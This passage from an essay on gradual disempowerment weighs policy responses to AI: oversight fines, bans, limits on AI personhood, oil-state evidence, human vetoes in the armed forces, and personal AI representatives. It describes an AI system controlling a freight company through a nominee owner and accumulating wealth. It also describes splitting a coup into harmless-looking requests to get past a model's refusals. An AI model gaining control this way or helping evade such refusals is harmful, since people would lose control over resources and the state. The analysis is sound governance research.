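| $12 million | No chance is high enough |

The gain from skipping review rises with the number of decisions. At 20,000 a day, full review costs about $12.5 million a year, so a lender that skipped all of it would save money even if it paid the fine every year. Better AI also raises the gain, since the lender loses less by leaving the AI's mistakes uncorrected. A fixed fine that deters firms when a legislature sets it can therefore stop deterring them a few years later.

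Fines linked to a company's size keep up better. For prohibited practices, the AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Before California's bill passed, the law firm Crowell reported that it set a civil penalty of $500 per violation, with possible punitive damages and lawyers' fees. If corroborating a dismissal takes two hours of a manager's time at $50 an hour, skipping it saves $100, so the penalty alone deters only if the chance of being caught is above 20%. The threat of a lawsuit would probably matter more, because a dismissed worker has a strong reason to complain, whereas someone refused a loan may never suspect that nobody read the application.

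The chance of being caught also depends on what inspectors look for. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. The lender with 71 reviewers would easily pass a checklist, since it has trained staff, an override button and a complete record of approvals. An experiment with planted errors might show that its oversight doesn't work, but a regulator with a small budget could run few of them.

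The lender could also use a second AI to sort the 10,000 decisions and send people only the 500 most doubtful, giving each of its ten reviewers 50 cases and almost ten minutes per case. This is probably the only way for a small staff to review so many decisions, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that any review of complex government processes may depend on more AI. But the second AI would then control which decisions people see. The lender could limit this danger by also sending reviewers a random sample of the decisions that the second AI had passed as safe.

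Green proposes relying less on individual reviewers and more on what he calls institutional oversight. A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. A welfare office that couldn't show that its officials caught errors would have to redesign the process or do without the algorithm.

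This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to automate, while people can still refuse. It is a better design than relying on a tired official as the safeguard. However, Green developed it for government, and a private lender has no equivalent public approval process. It also depends on elected bodies being willing to turn down a cheaper service, and it would need repeating whenever the AI or the officials' workload changed.

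### Fields where AI may not act alone

Some laws forbid AI from making the decisions in a whole kind of work. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that AB 1979, another California law, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. AI may advise, but a doctor or nurse must decide. The rule keeps someone who could lose their licence responsible for each decision, and hospitals still need trained professionals, who can refuse to follow a bad policy.

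The line between advice and replacement is hard to enforce. A doctor who accepts the AI's diagnosis after ten seconds has formally exercised judgment, and Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that bad advice can mislead even a doctor who takes longer. The line is harder still to enforce for AI agents, which carry out chains of actions without waiting for approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the usual models of human oversight assume a system that gives its output to a person. An agent that manages a hospital's beds might move 40 patients and rearrange the next day's operations before any doctor saw a recommendation. Legislators would have to specify which of those steps counted as medical judgment, and revise the list as hospitals found new uses for agents.

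Outright bans are easier to enforce than review requirements, because an inspector mainly has to establish that the company ran the system for the forbidden purpose, rather than how carefully a reviewer was thinking. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited several practices, including social scoring and, with limited exceptions, emotion recognition at work and in schools. From January 2027, California's AB 1883 will bar employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions, except for safety.

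These bans also cost companies little, since a warehouse can operate without software that reads its packers' faces. That makes the bans likely to last but limits what they can do against gradual disempowerment. They protect people from particular abuses of power but don't stop AI from taking over the work that makes people necessary.

### Owning nothing, controlling a company

If an AI system could own property, it could keep its earnings and use them to buy more computing power, and no shareholder would be entitled to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore list restrictions on AI owning assets and participating in markets as possible ways to limit its influence.

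Several US states have passed or considered laws to deny AI legal personhood, the status that allows a human being or a company to own property, sign contracts and sue. Idaho enacted one in 2022. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies in the state to grant or recognise personhood for AI, or for plants, bodies of water and the weather. Ohio legislators introduced House Bill 469 in 2025, which would deny AI personhood and also bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as company directors or officers.

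Such laws have two advantages. When an AI system causes damage, its owner or user cannot escape liability by claiming that the system itself was responsible. And if a society later wants to take back what AI controls, no AI system will have property rights to defend in court.

But a company is already a legal person, and an AI can control one without owning it. Suppose a retired accountant registers a freight company, holds all its shares and serves as its director, which would satisfy Ohio's proposed rule on directors. An AI system chooses the contracts, suppliers and investments, and she signs what it proposes in return for $50,000 a year. The company grows until it owns $40 million of warehouses and computing equipment. On paper, the AI owns nothing and the accountant could switch it off at any time. But she doesn't understand the business, her income depends on it, and every decision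 she has questioned has turned out well.

Kulveit and colleagues note that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves". They also cite earlier work on the many legal rights that companies share with people, which in the United States include the rights to political speech and to fund political activity. An AI that controlled the freight company could therefore have the accountant sign off on spending the company's money on politics, without breaking an ownership ban. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law might even let the nominal owner leave, for example after setting up two companies that own each other.

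A legislature could regulate control as well as ownership. It could require every company above a certain size to name a person who understands its main decisions and can reverse them, and it could punish people who lend their names to an AI. Many countries already apply similar rules to local residents who hold land or shares on behalf of foreigners. In those cases, investigators can look for a hidden person who receives the profits, but an accountant who lends her name to an AI isn't hiding anyone. To prove that she is only a nominal owner, investigators would have to show that she doesn't really exercise judgment, which is as difficult as proving that a reviewer approves cases without reading them.

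Even a perfectly enforced ban on AI systems owning property would not stop a factory owner from automating. The ban would matter mainly at a later stage, when AI systems could otherwise accumulate wealth that no human had a claim to.

### Stopgaps

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that limits on AI's influence "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps", although they may be important steps towards something more robust. Such limits usually prevent people from getting some of the value that AI could provide, and the more value is lost, the stronger the incentive to get around the limits. Competition between countries adds to this incentive, and both pressures grow as AI improves.

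Legislators have already begun delaying and narrowing legal limits on AI, while people still have their bargaining power. The EU postponed its oversight duties by 16 months before most of them had applied, and California narrowed its duty to investigate before the bill reached the governor.

California's experience also gives more reason for hope. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a broader No Robo Bosses bill, which would have covered hiring and promotion as well as dismissal. Its supporters returned with a narrower bill and won within a year. Organised workers can evidently still obtain limits on AI, even from a government that has rejected them before. This record is consistent with Douglas's view that such barriers are doomed in the long term but crucial in the short term.

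If the benefit of legal limits is short-term, their starting date matters almost as much as their content. The EU's duties for stand-alone systems begin in December 2027. If AI's task horizon reaches a working month by spring 2028, as the faster trend implies, companies will have had only a few months' experience of mandatory oversight, and many systems already in use will still be exempt.

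## Keeping governments answerable to citizens

Review requirements, bans and rules reserving jobs for people bind firms only while a government enforces them, and the same government can repeal them or exempt itself. Public wealth funds and taxes on AI also depend on officials keeping their promises. People can therefore protect themselves economically only if the government still answers to them.

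### Taxpayers, officials and soldiers

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and this gives people some power over their rulers. A government cannot send the police to every household, so it depends on most people paying their taxes more or less willingly. Officials can delay a harsh order or interpret it generously. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd that may include their relatives. Even a dictator must keep the security forces content, because they can overthrow him or stand aside while somebody else does.

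Kulveit and colleagues draw on historical research that traces mass schooling and wider political rights partly to states' need for motivated soldiers and for skilled workers who could help them compete economically. On this account, authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law for such reasons, and both countries became democracies about two generations later.

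AI could meet all three needs, and rulers would have reasons besides cost to use it. AI officials that stay under control do not take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. States that automate may also outcompete those that don't. A government that needs its people less listens to them less, and better surveillance could speed up this loop by letting the government stop protests before they began.

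All of this could happen without a dictator. Elected ministers might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law means. The ministers would then decide very little themselves, although voters would still choose them.

### The evidence from oil

No state has yet got most of its revenue from AI. The closest comparison is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens' work. In the political scientist Hazem Beblawi's definition, only a few people in such a state generate this income, while the majority distribute or use it. This definition would also fit a country funded mainly by the profits of automated data centres.

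Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether such income makes countries less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each government from 0 (least democratic) to 10 (most democratic) and measured reliance on oil by fuel exports as a share of GDP. Greater reliance predicted a lower score five years later, after allowing for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the country's earlier score. States as reliant as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports came to about 45% of GDP, lost about 1.5 points because of oil alone. The effect also appeared outside the Middle East. Crop exports had no such effect. The theory predicts this, because farming employs many people and most of its income goes to private hands.

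Ross found tentative support for three explanations. Oil-rich governments can tax people lightly and spend generously, which weakens demands for a say in government. They can also spend more on their armed forces. And oil wealth draws few people into the industrial and service jobs that tend to go with democracy. Allowing for taxation reduced the estimated harm from oil by 17%, compared with 7% for government consumption and 6% for military spending, so each accounted for only part of the effect.

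Ross's model also predicts what would happen if a country of 20 million people discovered oil and began exporting $10 billion worth a year.

| Income per person before the discovery | New exports relative to the existing economy | Predicted change in democracy score after five years |
|---|---|---|
| $800 | 63% | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | 29% | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | 6% | −0.16 |

The richer country in the table loses less only because $10 billion is small compared with its economy. Under Ross's formula, a rich country whose new exports equalled 63% of its economy would lose as much as the poor one. AI revenue could plausibly become that large, so the table gives little reason to think that wealth would protect a democracy.

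Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published the most influential challenge, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, in 2011. They used data going back to 1800 and compared each country with its own past. This controls for lasting differences between countries, such as culture, that might explain both dictatorship and reliance on oil. They found no evidence that oil held back democracy. Ross had reported in a footnote that the effect of oil in his own data lost statistical significance when he made a similar comparison.

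Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person a year before 1918, and foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and began to receive the money themselves. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it democratised more than twice as often as countries with it. Lall later handled the missing data differently and also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy only after the nationalisations.

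Researchers still disagree about whether oil income hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, find no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy and civil rights. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that oil arguably financed decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico became democracies while major oil producers. But Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries after their oil output peaked. Ten years later, 33 had become more democratic, and the group had gained relative to the worldwide trend. This fits the theory well, although a government that loses its main income may also fall because of the resulting economic crisis, whether or not it starts taxing people.

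The evidence that oil helps dictatorships survive seems stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies. Norway relied on fuel exports for about 13% of its GDP in 1995, and Ross notes that large discoveries had no visible antidemocratic effect there, in Britain or in the United States. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. It also saved much of the revenue in a public fund and kept heavy taxes on people's pay and spending. Norway shows that strong institutions can withstand a windfall while the state still needs workers, officials and soldiers, but a state that ran on AI would have the windfall without needing those people.

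Andersen and Ross's findings suggest that AI taxes and public wealth funds could weaken democracy. On their account, oil began to hold back democracy when governments, rather than companies, received the profits. A government that captured AI profits to support households would be in the same position. It would also gain economic leverage over people who no longer had any over it, an example of burden shifting. If it left the profits with the AI companies, the companies would have the leverage instead.

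### Does being taxed make people demand more?

The rentier-state theory assumes that people who pay for a government expect something in return. Historians have used this idea to explain the rise of parliaments in early modern Europe, where rulers who needed money for wars had to make concessions to the people they taxed. Ross cites a sceptic, John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had caused revolts but not pressure for democracy.

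*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) tested the idea in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government began its first citywide campaign to collect property tax from ordinary residents, and randomly chose which of 356 neighbourhoods to start in. In those neighbourhoods, collectors went door to door, registered each owner, asked for the tax and issued printed receipts. Owners in the other neighbourhoods were supposed to go to the tax ministry and pay, but hardly anyone did.

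The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Weigel then counted who attended town hall meetings or submitted an evaluation of the government, either of which cost the average participant about a day's household income. Participation was about 5 percentage points (31%) higher in the taxed neighbourhoods, which implies that roughly 21% of residents took part there, compared with 16% in the untaxed ones. The difference showed no sign of fading over the period he studied, on average eight months after collection.

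Participation was associated with being registered as a taxpayer, but people who had paid were no more likely to take part than their neighbours who had not. In most comments at the meetings, residents demanded better services or a more inclusive government in exchange for paying in future. One resident complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" Weigel concludes that bargaining explains the results best, though some people may also have seen the campaign as a sign that the government had become more capable and was worth lobbying.

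The campaign shows that taxation can make people speak up, but the study did not test whether the government gave them what they asked for. Participation was also unequal, as 75% of those who attended the town halls were men, according to ICTD, a research centre on taxation.

Paler (2013), *Keeping the Public Purse*, studied the same problem in an experiment with 1,863 citizens in Indonesia. The experiment was part of a public awareness campaign and varied whether people thought of their government's money as coming from taxes or from windfalls. According to the Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?*, people were more motivated to monitor and punish the government when they paid taxes. A later team reran the analysis and reproduced seven of the eight claims it checked, according to *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in FORRT's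 atlas of replications.

The experiments give better evidence of cause and effect than the comparisons between countries, but they cover shorter periods and were run in poorer places than those where AI is likely to provide most of the revenue first. They also suggest that the form of a tax matters. ICTD points to early evidence that indirect taxes, which people pay through higher prices, prompt less participation than a visible tax like Kananga's. The spending tax that Korinek and Lockwood recommend could therefore help the budget but give people only a weak reason to make demands of their government.

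A government might keep a small direct tax on everybody to preserve the habit of asking what the money is for, but refusing to pay would give citizens no bargaining power if the government could deduct the tax from money it already pays them. Suppose it pays each adult $20,000 a year from AI revenue and takes back $2,000 in tax. A resident who refuses to pay will receive $18,000 instead. Kananga's residents had bargaining power because the government could not get the money without them.

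### Promises in a constitution

A constitution can protect people's rights and payments from an ordinary majority. Alaska's guarantees the state's oil fund but not the dividend paid from it, so the governor was able to halve the payment with a veto. Citizens could write constitutional guarantees for AI revenue, free elections and access to the courts while they still have the bargaining power to get them adopted.

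A court has no police of its own and depends on officials to carry out its rulings. Officials who defy a court usually risk strikes, mass protest or defeat at the next election. A government that didn't need officials, workers or voters could delay a court-ordered payment, appoint friendlier judges or ignore the judgment.

Legislators could strengthen a promise to stay answerable to citizens by making government powers expire unless renewed. After 1689, English law forbade the Crown to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and Parliament authorised military discipline for only about a year at a time. The Crown had to keep summoning Parliament or lose its legal authority over the army. A constitution could treat AI revenue similarly, so that a government's right to spend it expired every two years unless the legislature renewed it after an election. A government that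 wanted to ignore its citizens would then have to break the law openly to keep spending the money, which would give judges, officials and the public a clear occasion to resist.

The English deadline worked because the Crown also needed Parliament's money to pay the soldiers. A government that received AI revenue directly and commanded an automated army could ignore the deadline. The rule would be much stronger if a separate institution held the money and could release it only after seeing proof of renewal, though that institution would need protection from the government.

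### Assemblies and faster consultation

Officials who use AI may be able to write rules much faster than the public can respond. Kulveit and colleagues therefore recommend democratic processes that are faster, more representative and more robust.

Citizens' assemblies could make governments more representative. Organisers draw the members by lottery, and the members hear evidence over several weekends, then make recommendations. Members have no campaigns to finance, so companies have fewer ways to influence them. But assemblies usually only advise. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters chose to repeal it in the referendum that followed in 2018. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly unfiltered, then rejected three of the 149, and parliament weakened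 others. Both governments had to consider the next election, and a government that no longer had to could ignore an assembly's recommendations.

AI could make deliberation cheaper and quicker. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. The system drafts possible group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and selects one likely to win broad support. The members then criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

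More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were fellow participants rather than professionals, so this is a modest result. Even so, a system that can mediate for six people could mediate for thousands of groups at once, which no team of human mediators could do.

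The system helps people agree on a statement but does not make a government act on it. Whoever runs the system also gains some control over the agenda, because the group discusses only the drafts it receives. To check for this, a legislature could give the same opinions to several independently built systems and investigate whenever their drafts differed substantially.

Governments may like consultation for the legitimacy it brings rather than the influence it gives citizens. IGC's *Can participatory budgeting build government legitimacy and tax revenues in weak states?* describes digital town halls in Sierra Leone, where residents used mobile phones to take part in budget decisions. Such town halls can make a government seem more legitimate, but only supporters of the incumbent became more willing to pay their taxes. A state that did not need taxes might still want the legitimacy, and could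 hold such consultations while giving up very little power.

### When the public's attention is the weak point

Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that more direct democracy would serve people better in the long run, because it would make the state more vulnerable to harmful cultural shifts. Giving people more control over the state helps only if they still form their own opinions. If AI systems shape what people believe and care about, a weekly referendum would turn each shift in opinion into law before anyone had time to reconsider.

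Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, a workshop paper, builds a whole account of disempowerment on a related worry. Policy myopia is the tendency to respond to visible crises while neglecting slower but more serious dangers. Sahoo argues that it would grow worse in three connected ways:

- **Salience capture.** AI systems that select information to hold attention make emotional, short-term issues seem most urgent, and institutions learn to respond to those.
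- **Capacity cascade.** Each emergency uses up money and staff. Experts in long-term problems leave, and the institution eventually lacks the people to question what its AI recommends.
- **Value lock-in.** The AI systems go on pursuing the values that people gave them years earlier, and nobody retains the capacity to revise them.

Suppose a health ministry has 20 analysts who study future epidemics. A video about dirty hospital kitchens spreads widely, so the minister moves eight analysts to kitchen inspections. The minister reassigns six more after another scandal. Both decisions are popular, but the remaining six analysts resign because they can never finish anything. When an AI system later recommends closing the country's vaccine factory to save money, nobody in the ministry can tell whether that is wise.

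In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years if nobody intervenes. Adding formal ways to contest decisions and guaranteed attention for high-impact problems delays this to 25 to 35 years but does not avert it. The model has a threshold below which recovery becomes infeasible, so the dates illustrate the argument and are poor evidence of when, or whether, a real government would reach that point. The capacity cascade is the most convincing part, because a ministry can check it by counting the experts in long-term problems it still employs.

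Sahoo proposes deliberately accepting some inefficiency. Institutions concerned with prevention would have constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority could change. People would have to deliberate on certain major decisions even if an AI could decide better, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they don't practice it. Regions and generations would hold their own continuing debates about values. Limits on capital flows and corporate political speech would make it harder for economic problems to spread to politics and culture.

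The protected budgets would have kept the epidemic analysts in their jobs. But Sahoo also argues that institutions abandon human deliberation because it is costly, and they have the same reason to abandon rules that require it. A supermajority requirement makes repeal harder only while officials feel bound by it, so somebody who does not share the ministry's incentives would have to enforce these protections.

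### Laws that people can follow

Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could draft laws so suited to machines that people would need AI's help to navigate them. They suggest requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable to humans.

A legislature could test whether citizens understand a law before it takes effect. It might give a draft benefits law to 200 residents chosen at random, describe ten families, and ask which of them qualify. If the residents averaged fewer than eight correct answers, the drafters would have to simplify the law. Everybody could then see what they were owed, but some people would receive less than they need, because a short statute would have to ignore a hundred details about each family that an AI-run agency could take into account.

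Such a requirement also needs someone to enforce it. The US Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to write clearly for the public, but it exempts regulations and bars courts from reviewing whether agencies comply. A stronger law would let judges suspend any rule that failed the test. Even then, a resident who understands why the state wrongly stopped her payments still needs a judge who can order them restored and officials who will obey that order.

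### Police and soldiers who can refuse

One person's refusal to follow orders rarely protects the public if the ruler can find somebody else. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but his superiors replaced him and the army crushed the protests. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

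The number of people a ruler needs therefore matters a great deal. The table gives the chance that an order goes ahead if each person whose approval it requires can block it and decides independently.

| People who must approve | Each has a 20% chance of refusing | Each has a 2% chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 98% |
| 10 | 11% | 82% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 13% |

A ruler who needs ten ordinary officers to obey will probably fail, but will probably succeed if he can choose ten loyalists. Soldiers also influence one another, so one refusal may encourage many more, or fear may silence everybody. But a ruler can choose ten people far more carefully than 100,000, so a law that merely put a human in charge of each fleet of armed drones would lose most of the protection that a large human force provides. To keep that protection, the law would also have to set minimum numbers of people,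 require recruitment from the whole population, and stop any one politician from quickly dismissing those who refuse orders.

Competition makes such rules risky in war, but less so in domestic policing. No foreign rival gains much if riot police wait ten minutes for a person to approve the use of force, so a country could keep people in charge of policing at little risk. It would also have to forbid using its military machines against its own population, since otherwise the government could send those in place of the police.

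The people this safeguard protects can help enforce it, which is an advantage over a constitutional promise or an assembly. Police officers and soldiers who hold real vetoes can resist a government that tries to abolish them. That advantage disappears as automation proceeds, and once half of the personnel have been replaced, the rest will be much less able to object. A country would therefore need to fix the minimum while its forces are still mostly human.

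### AI systems that refuse to help seize power

Developers can also try to make AI systems refuse to help people take power illegitimately, as a soldier might. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its Claude models should behave. In it, the company instructs Claude not to help any person or group concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. Anthropic explains that people seizing power have historically needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check by doing the work of those others. It tells Claude to judge legitimacy by considering whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly.

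This would address the state's loop directly if it worked, because a ruler who replaced the soldiers with AI would still face a force that could refuse orders. But a conspirator can divide the task so that no single request reveals a coup. One AI system might book transport for an unusual number of troops, another draft an emergency decree, and a third schedule a telephone outage. Among 100,000 soldiers, some will also probably see through a false story, whereas copies of the same model tend to make the same mistake and may all be fooled.

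The developer is the main enforcer of its own rules, and it can change them or retrain the model. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, so a specialised version for a government might behave differently. A government could also order a developer to remove the restriction, buy from a less scrupulous competitor or train its own system. Citizens who still have political leverage could demand a law requiring every AI system in the police and armed forces to refuse unlawful orders. Independent inspectors could then plant unlawful orders to see which systems obeyed. Using models from several developers would also prevent one company, or one official with access to it, from changing the behaviour of the entire force.

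AI systems that can refuse a tyrant's orders can also refuse those of an elected government. If they mistook a lawful emergency order for a coup, they could paralyse the state when people most needed it. And if they had the final say on who may rule, people would have lost influence over the state in another way. Developers could reduce this danger by limiting the systems to stopping work and alerting a court and the legislature, which would decide whether the order was lawful. The court and the legislature would have to be independent enough of the government to rule against it.

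## An AI representative for every person

AI systems that refuse unlawful orders would protect citizens by limiting what their rulers can do. Another proposal is to give each citizen an AI representative, which would advise that person and act in their interests, even when these conflict with those of its developer or the government. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* bases part of its optimism on the truthful AI advisers that the heads of AI companies and powerful states would have. In May 2025, Greenblatt proposed in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* that everyone should have an AI representative.

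He argues that this would solve most of the problem if the representatives were loyal, as capable as their competitors, and available before people had lost much power. The proposal is meant to help people use the votes, savings and legal rights they still have, but it would not make anyone's work necessary again.

### What a representative would do

Suppose the former bus driver has a vote, modest savings and a few shares. A representative would invest the savings as skilfully as a bank's AI invests a rich client's. It would warn the driver if shareholders were losing control of a company, or if a new law would leave voters unable to remove the government. It would also point out when the driver seemed to be making a mistake by the driver's own standards, though the driver could turn this advice off. If instructed, it could also act for the driver, for example by voting the shares or negotiating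 a contract.

Greenblatt describes the financial part as strategy stealing, which means copying whatever works for more powerful actors. A small saver's representative can use the same investment methods that make a billionaire's wealth grow. But it can't copy the billionaire's ability to reinvest nearly everything, so a family that lives on its dividends would still fall behind. The political part of the job looks more promising, because people don't lose voting power when they spend their income on food.

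Greenblatt is unsure whether good representatives would arrive in time. He wants companies to release new models often, so that the public's AI does not lag far behind the models they use internally. He also favours public demonstrations of what AI can do, to encourage people to negotiate while they still have power. He spent only about an hour and a half on these proposals, and he doubts that gradual disempowerment would strip all humans of power.

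### Opening the models to other trainers

Only a few companies train the most capable models, and a representative built by one of them might serve the company first. Greenblatt's solution is mandatory interoperability, a duty on AI companies to let others adapt and realign their models through deep technical access. It would work in five steps:

1. The company opens its model to outside training. Outsiders must be able to run the model on any text, score each fragment of its output, calculate how its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) produced that output, and change them. They must also be able to attach small components that read the model's internal state.
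2. Somebody independent makes sure the access is real. Inspectors could check the company's interface for tampering. A more robust option might be for the company to give its weights to several secure third parties, which would run the interface themselves.
3. Other organisations adapt the model. A trade union, a consumer association and a start-up could each train a version and compete over how faithfully it serves its users.
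4. A separate layer screens for catastrophic misuse, since somebody could otherwise train the model to help make biological weapons. The strictest controls would cover only dangers of this kind, under a common standard.
5. The company sells access as a commodity. It may not use its terms of service to control what the adapted models do. At the very least, it must publish those terms and its process for banning users.

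Greenblatt prefers interoperability to forcing companies to publish their weights, which he considers dangerous and very hard to achieve. He hopes interoperability would bring much of the competition that open-source models bring, while leaving AI companies' profits roughly unchanged.

He compares it to the unbundling of telecoms and utilities. In an unbundled electricity market, the company that owns the wires has to carry power for competing suppliers, so a household can change supplier without a second set of cables. Similarly, an AI company would own the expensive underlying model, and people would choose who adapted it for them. He also gives the example of Chromium, the shared software on which several companies build their web browsers.

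Regulators would have to monitor the price of access. If a company sold its own assistant for $20 a month and charged competitors $19 for access to the model, competitors that matched its price would have only $1 left to cover their other costs. Electricity is also the same whoever sells it, but a model may retain biases or hidden loyalties from its original training after someone else has adapted it. The driver could then change supplier and still have a representative that favoured the original developer.

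One reader of Greenblatt's post doubted that people need fine-tuning access, because models are already trained to be helpful and a prompt can hold whatever useful personal data most people have. The reader added that AI companies get their power from their profits and from having better models than the public, and that fine-tuning access changes neither. Others replied that the organisations adapting the models might capture some of those profits, and that the public could safely use models too dangerous to publish. Laine welcomed the proposal and expects that aligning a model to one person will take more than prompting. The best argument for deep access seems to be loyalty, because a prompt can give a model information about its user but can't reliably remove what the developer trained it to favour.

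### Who pays and who controls the supplier

People without wages could not pay for a capable representative themselves. If a country of 50 million adults gave each one $2 worth of AI a day, it would spend $36.5 billion a year. OpenAI says its median researcher already uses 1,200 times as much per day. A universal service could therefore be expensive for the state and still leave its users with far less AI than the people they had to bargain with.

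Whoever paid for the representatives would also have a chance to take control of them. Another critic of Greenblatt's proposal argued that a system of loyal representatives would be the largest obstacle to anyone seeking more power, so everyone in power would try to dismantle or capture it. A government might demand that every representative put the law first, which would seem reasonable, but it could then change the law. For instance, if it banned the disruption of public services, representatives would have to stop helping their clients organise a strike.

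A third participant objected that the powerful are not a single group. Even a president has to win support from factions that want different things, and each faction would have its own AI. Some factions would try to corrupt the system and others would defend it. This is a fair point about today's democracies, but the defenders need a reason to care about ordinary people, such as wanting their votes. Interoperability would help by letting people leave a captured supplier, as long as the government did not decide which suppliers qualified for the subsidy.

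### When companies and states have representatives too

Kulveit replied to Greenblatt that June in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025). His original paper had recommended AI delegates, and he still expects them to help a little, but he objects that entities other than people would have them too.

He imagines, for illustration, that people hold 60% of the world's agency, companies 20% and states 20%, and that every person then receives an AI representative. If companies and states received none, people's share would grow, but this scenario doesn't explain how the organisations that pay for AI development would end up without it. If companies and states also have representatives, the quality will probably vary. Every citizen might be guaranteed some minimum, but anyone who spent more on computation would have a far more capable system.

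A large company can already hire better lawyers than the person suing it, and Kulveit expects the gap to widen. Humans do a company's thinking today, so the person suing faces other humans and can sometimes outwit them. In future, the same person might have a cheap model, while the company has the best one available and as much computing power as it wants to buy.

Companies would also gain more from AI than people would. A brain is good at running one person but much less suited to running a company, which has to divide its thinking among many employees and loses time and information as they coordinate. AI could remove those losses. Kulveit bets that it is "easier to upload Google" than to upload a person.

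Limiting companies to models no better than everyone else's would not be enough, because a company could run many copies that shared information and followed a single plan. Personal representatives would serve clients with different goals and might struggle to act together. Kulveit therefore thinks people need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. On this view, representatives can help citizens hold their government accountable but cannot replace a government with that commitment.

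Kulveit does not claim to have proved this. He says researchers lack a theory of how differences in cognitive power affect the bargains people can reach, and that his group had to cut its experiments almost to nothing for lack of funding. In the comments on *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, one reader proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful representative, and that the representatives debate under fixed rules in a parliament as large as the population. The reader thought this would work only if the government banned stronger private systems. The proposal therefore requires a trustworthy government from the start, even though the representatives are supposed to protect people from untrustworthy ones.

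### Why the proposal depends on coordination

Another reader replied that representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators, so companies would not have all the advantage. Suppose, as a simple model, that influence over a decision is proportional to the resources spent on it. If one person spends 1 unit and a company spends 100, the person has 1/101 of the influence, or about 1%. If 1,000 people each spend 1 unit on the same goal against the company's 100, together they have 1,000/1,100, or about 91%.

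However, the people must agree on the goal. If 500 of them side with the company, that side has 600 of the 1,100 units, or 55%, and prevails. Each person also has a reason to let the others pay, since the thousandth person to join raises the group's share by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Representatives could deal with this by exchanging promises under which each client pays only if, say, 900 others do. Negotiating 1,000 such promises would be tedious for people but easy for AI.

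If Kulveit's worry about unequal intelligence is right, pooling is even more important. A representative with ten times the computing power of another may have much more than ten times the influence, because it can anticipate everything the weaker one tries. The table compares influence that is proportional to each representative's resources with influence that rises with their square.

| Who faces the company's 100 units | Share if influence is proportional | Share if influence rises with the square |
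|---|---|---|
| One person with 1 unit | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 people with separate representatives | 91% | 9% |
| 1,000 people who pool their money in one representative | 91% | 99% |

In the second case, one expensive representative beats a thousand cheap ones, even if the thousand all want the same thing. People would then do better to fund strong shared representatives, as union members pay for a skilled negotiator. But they would again depend on an organisation they had to keep under control.

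Company shares would be a natural place to start pooling influence. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes using AI to represent shareholders' preferences at a scale that would be impractical if each shareholder had to study every vote. Millions of savers could then influence companies without attending their meetings.

Even a united public would lose its lead if its resources grew more slowly than the company's. If the public's resources grew 3% a year and the company's grew 20%, the company would catch up after about 15 years.

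### What a representative can bargain with

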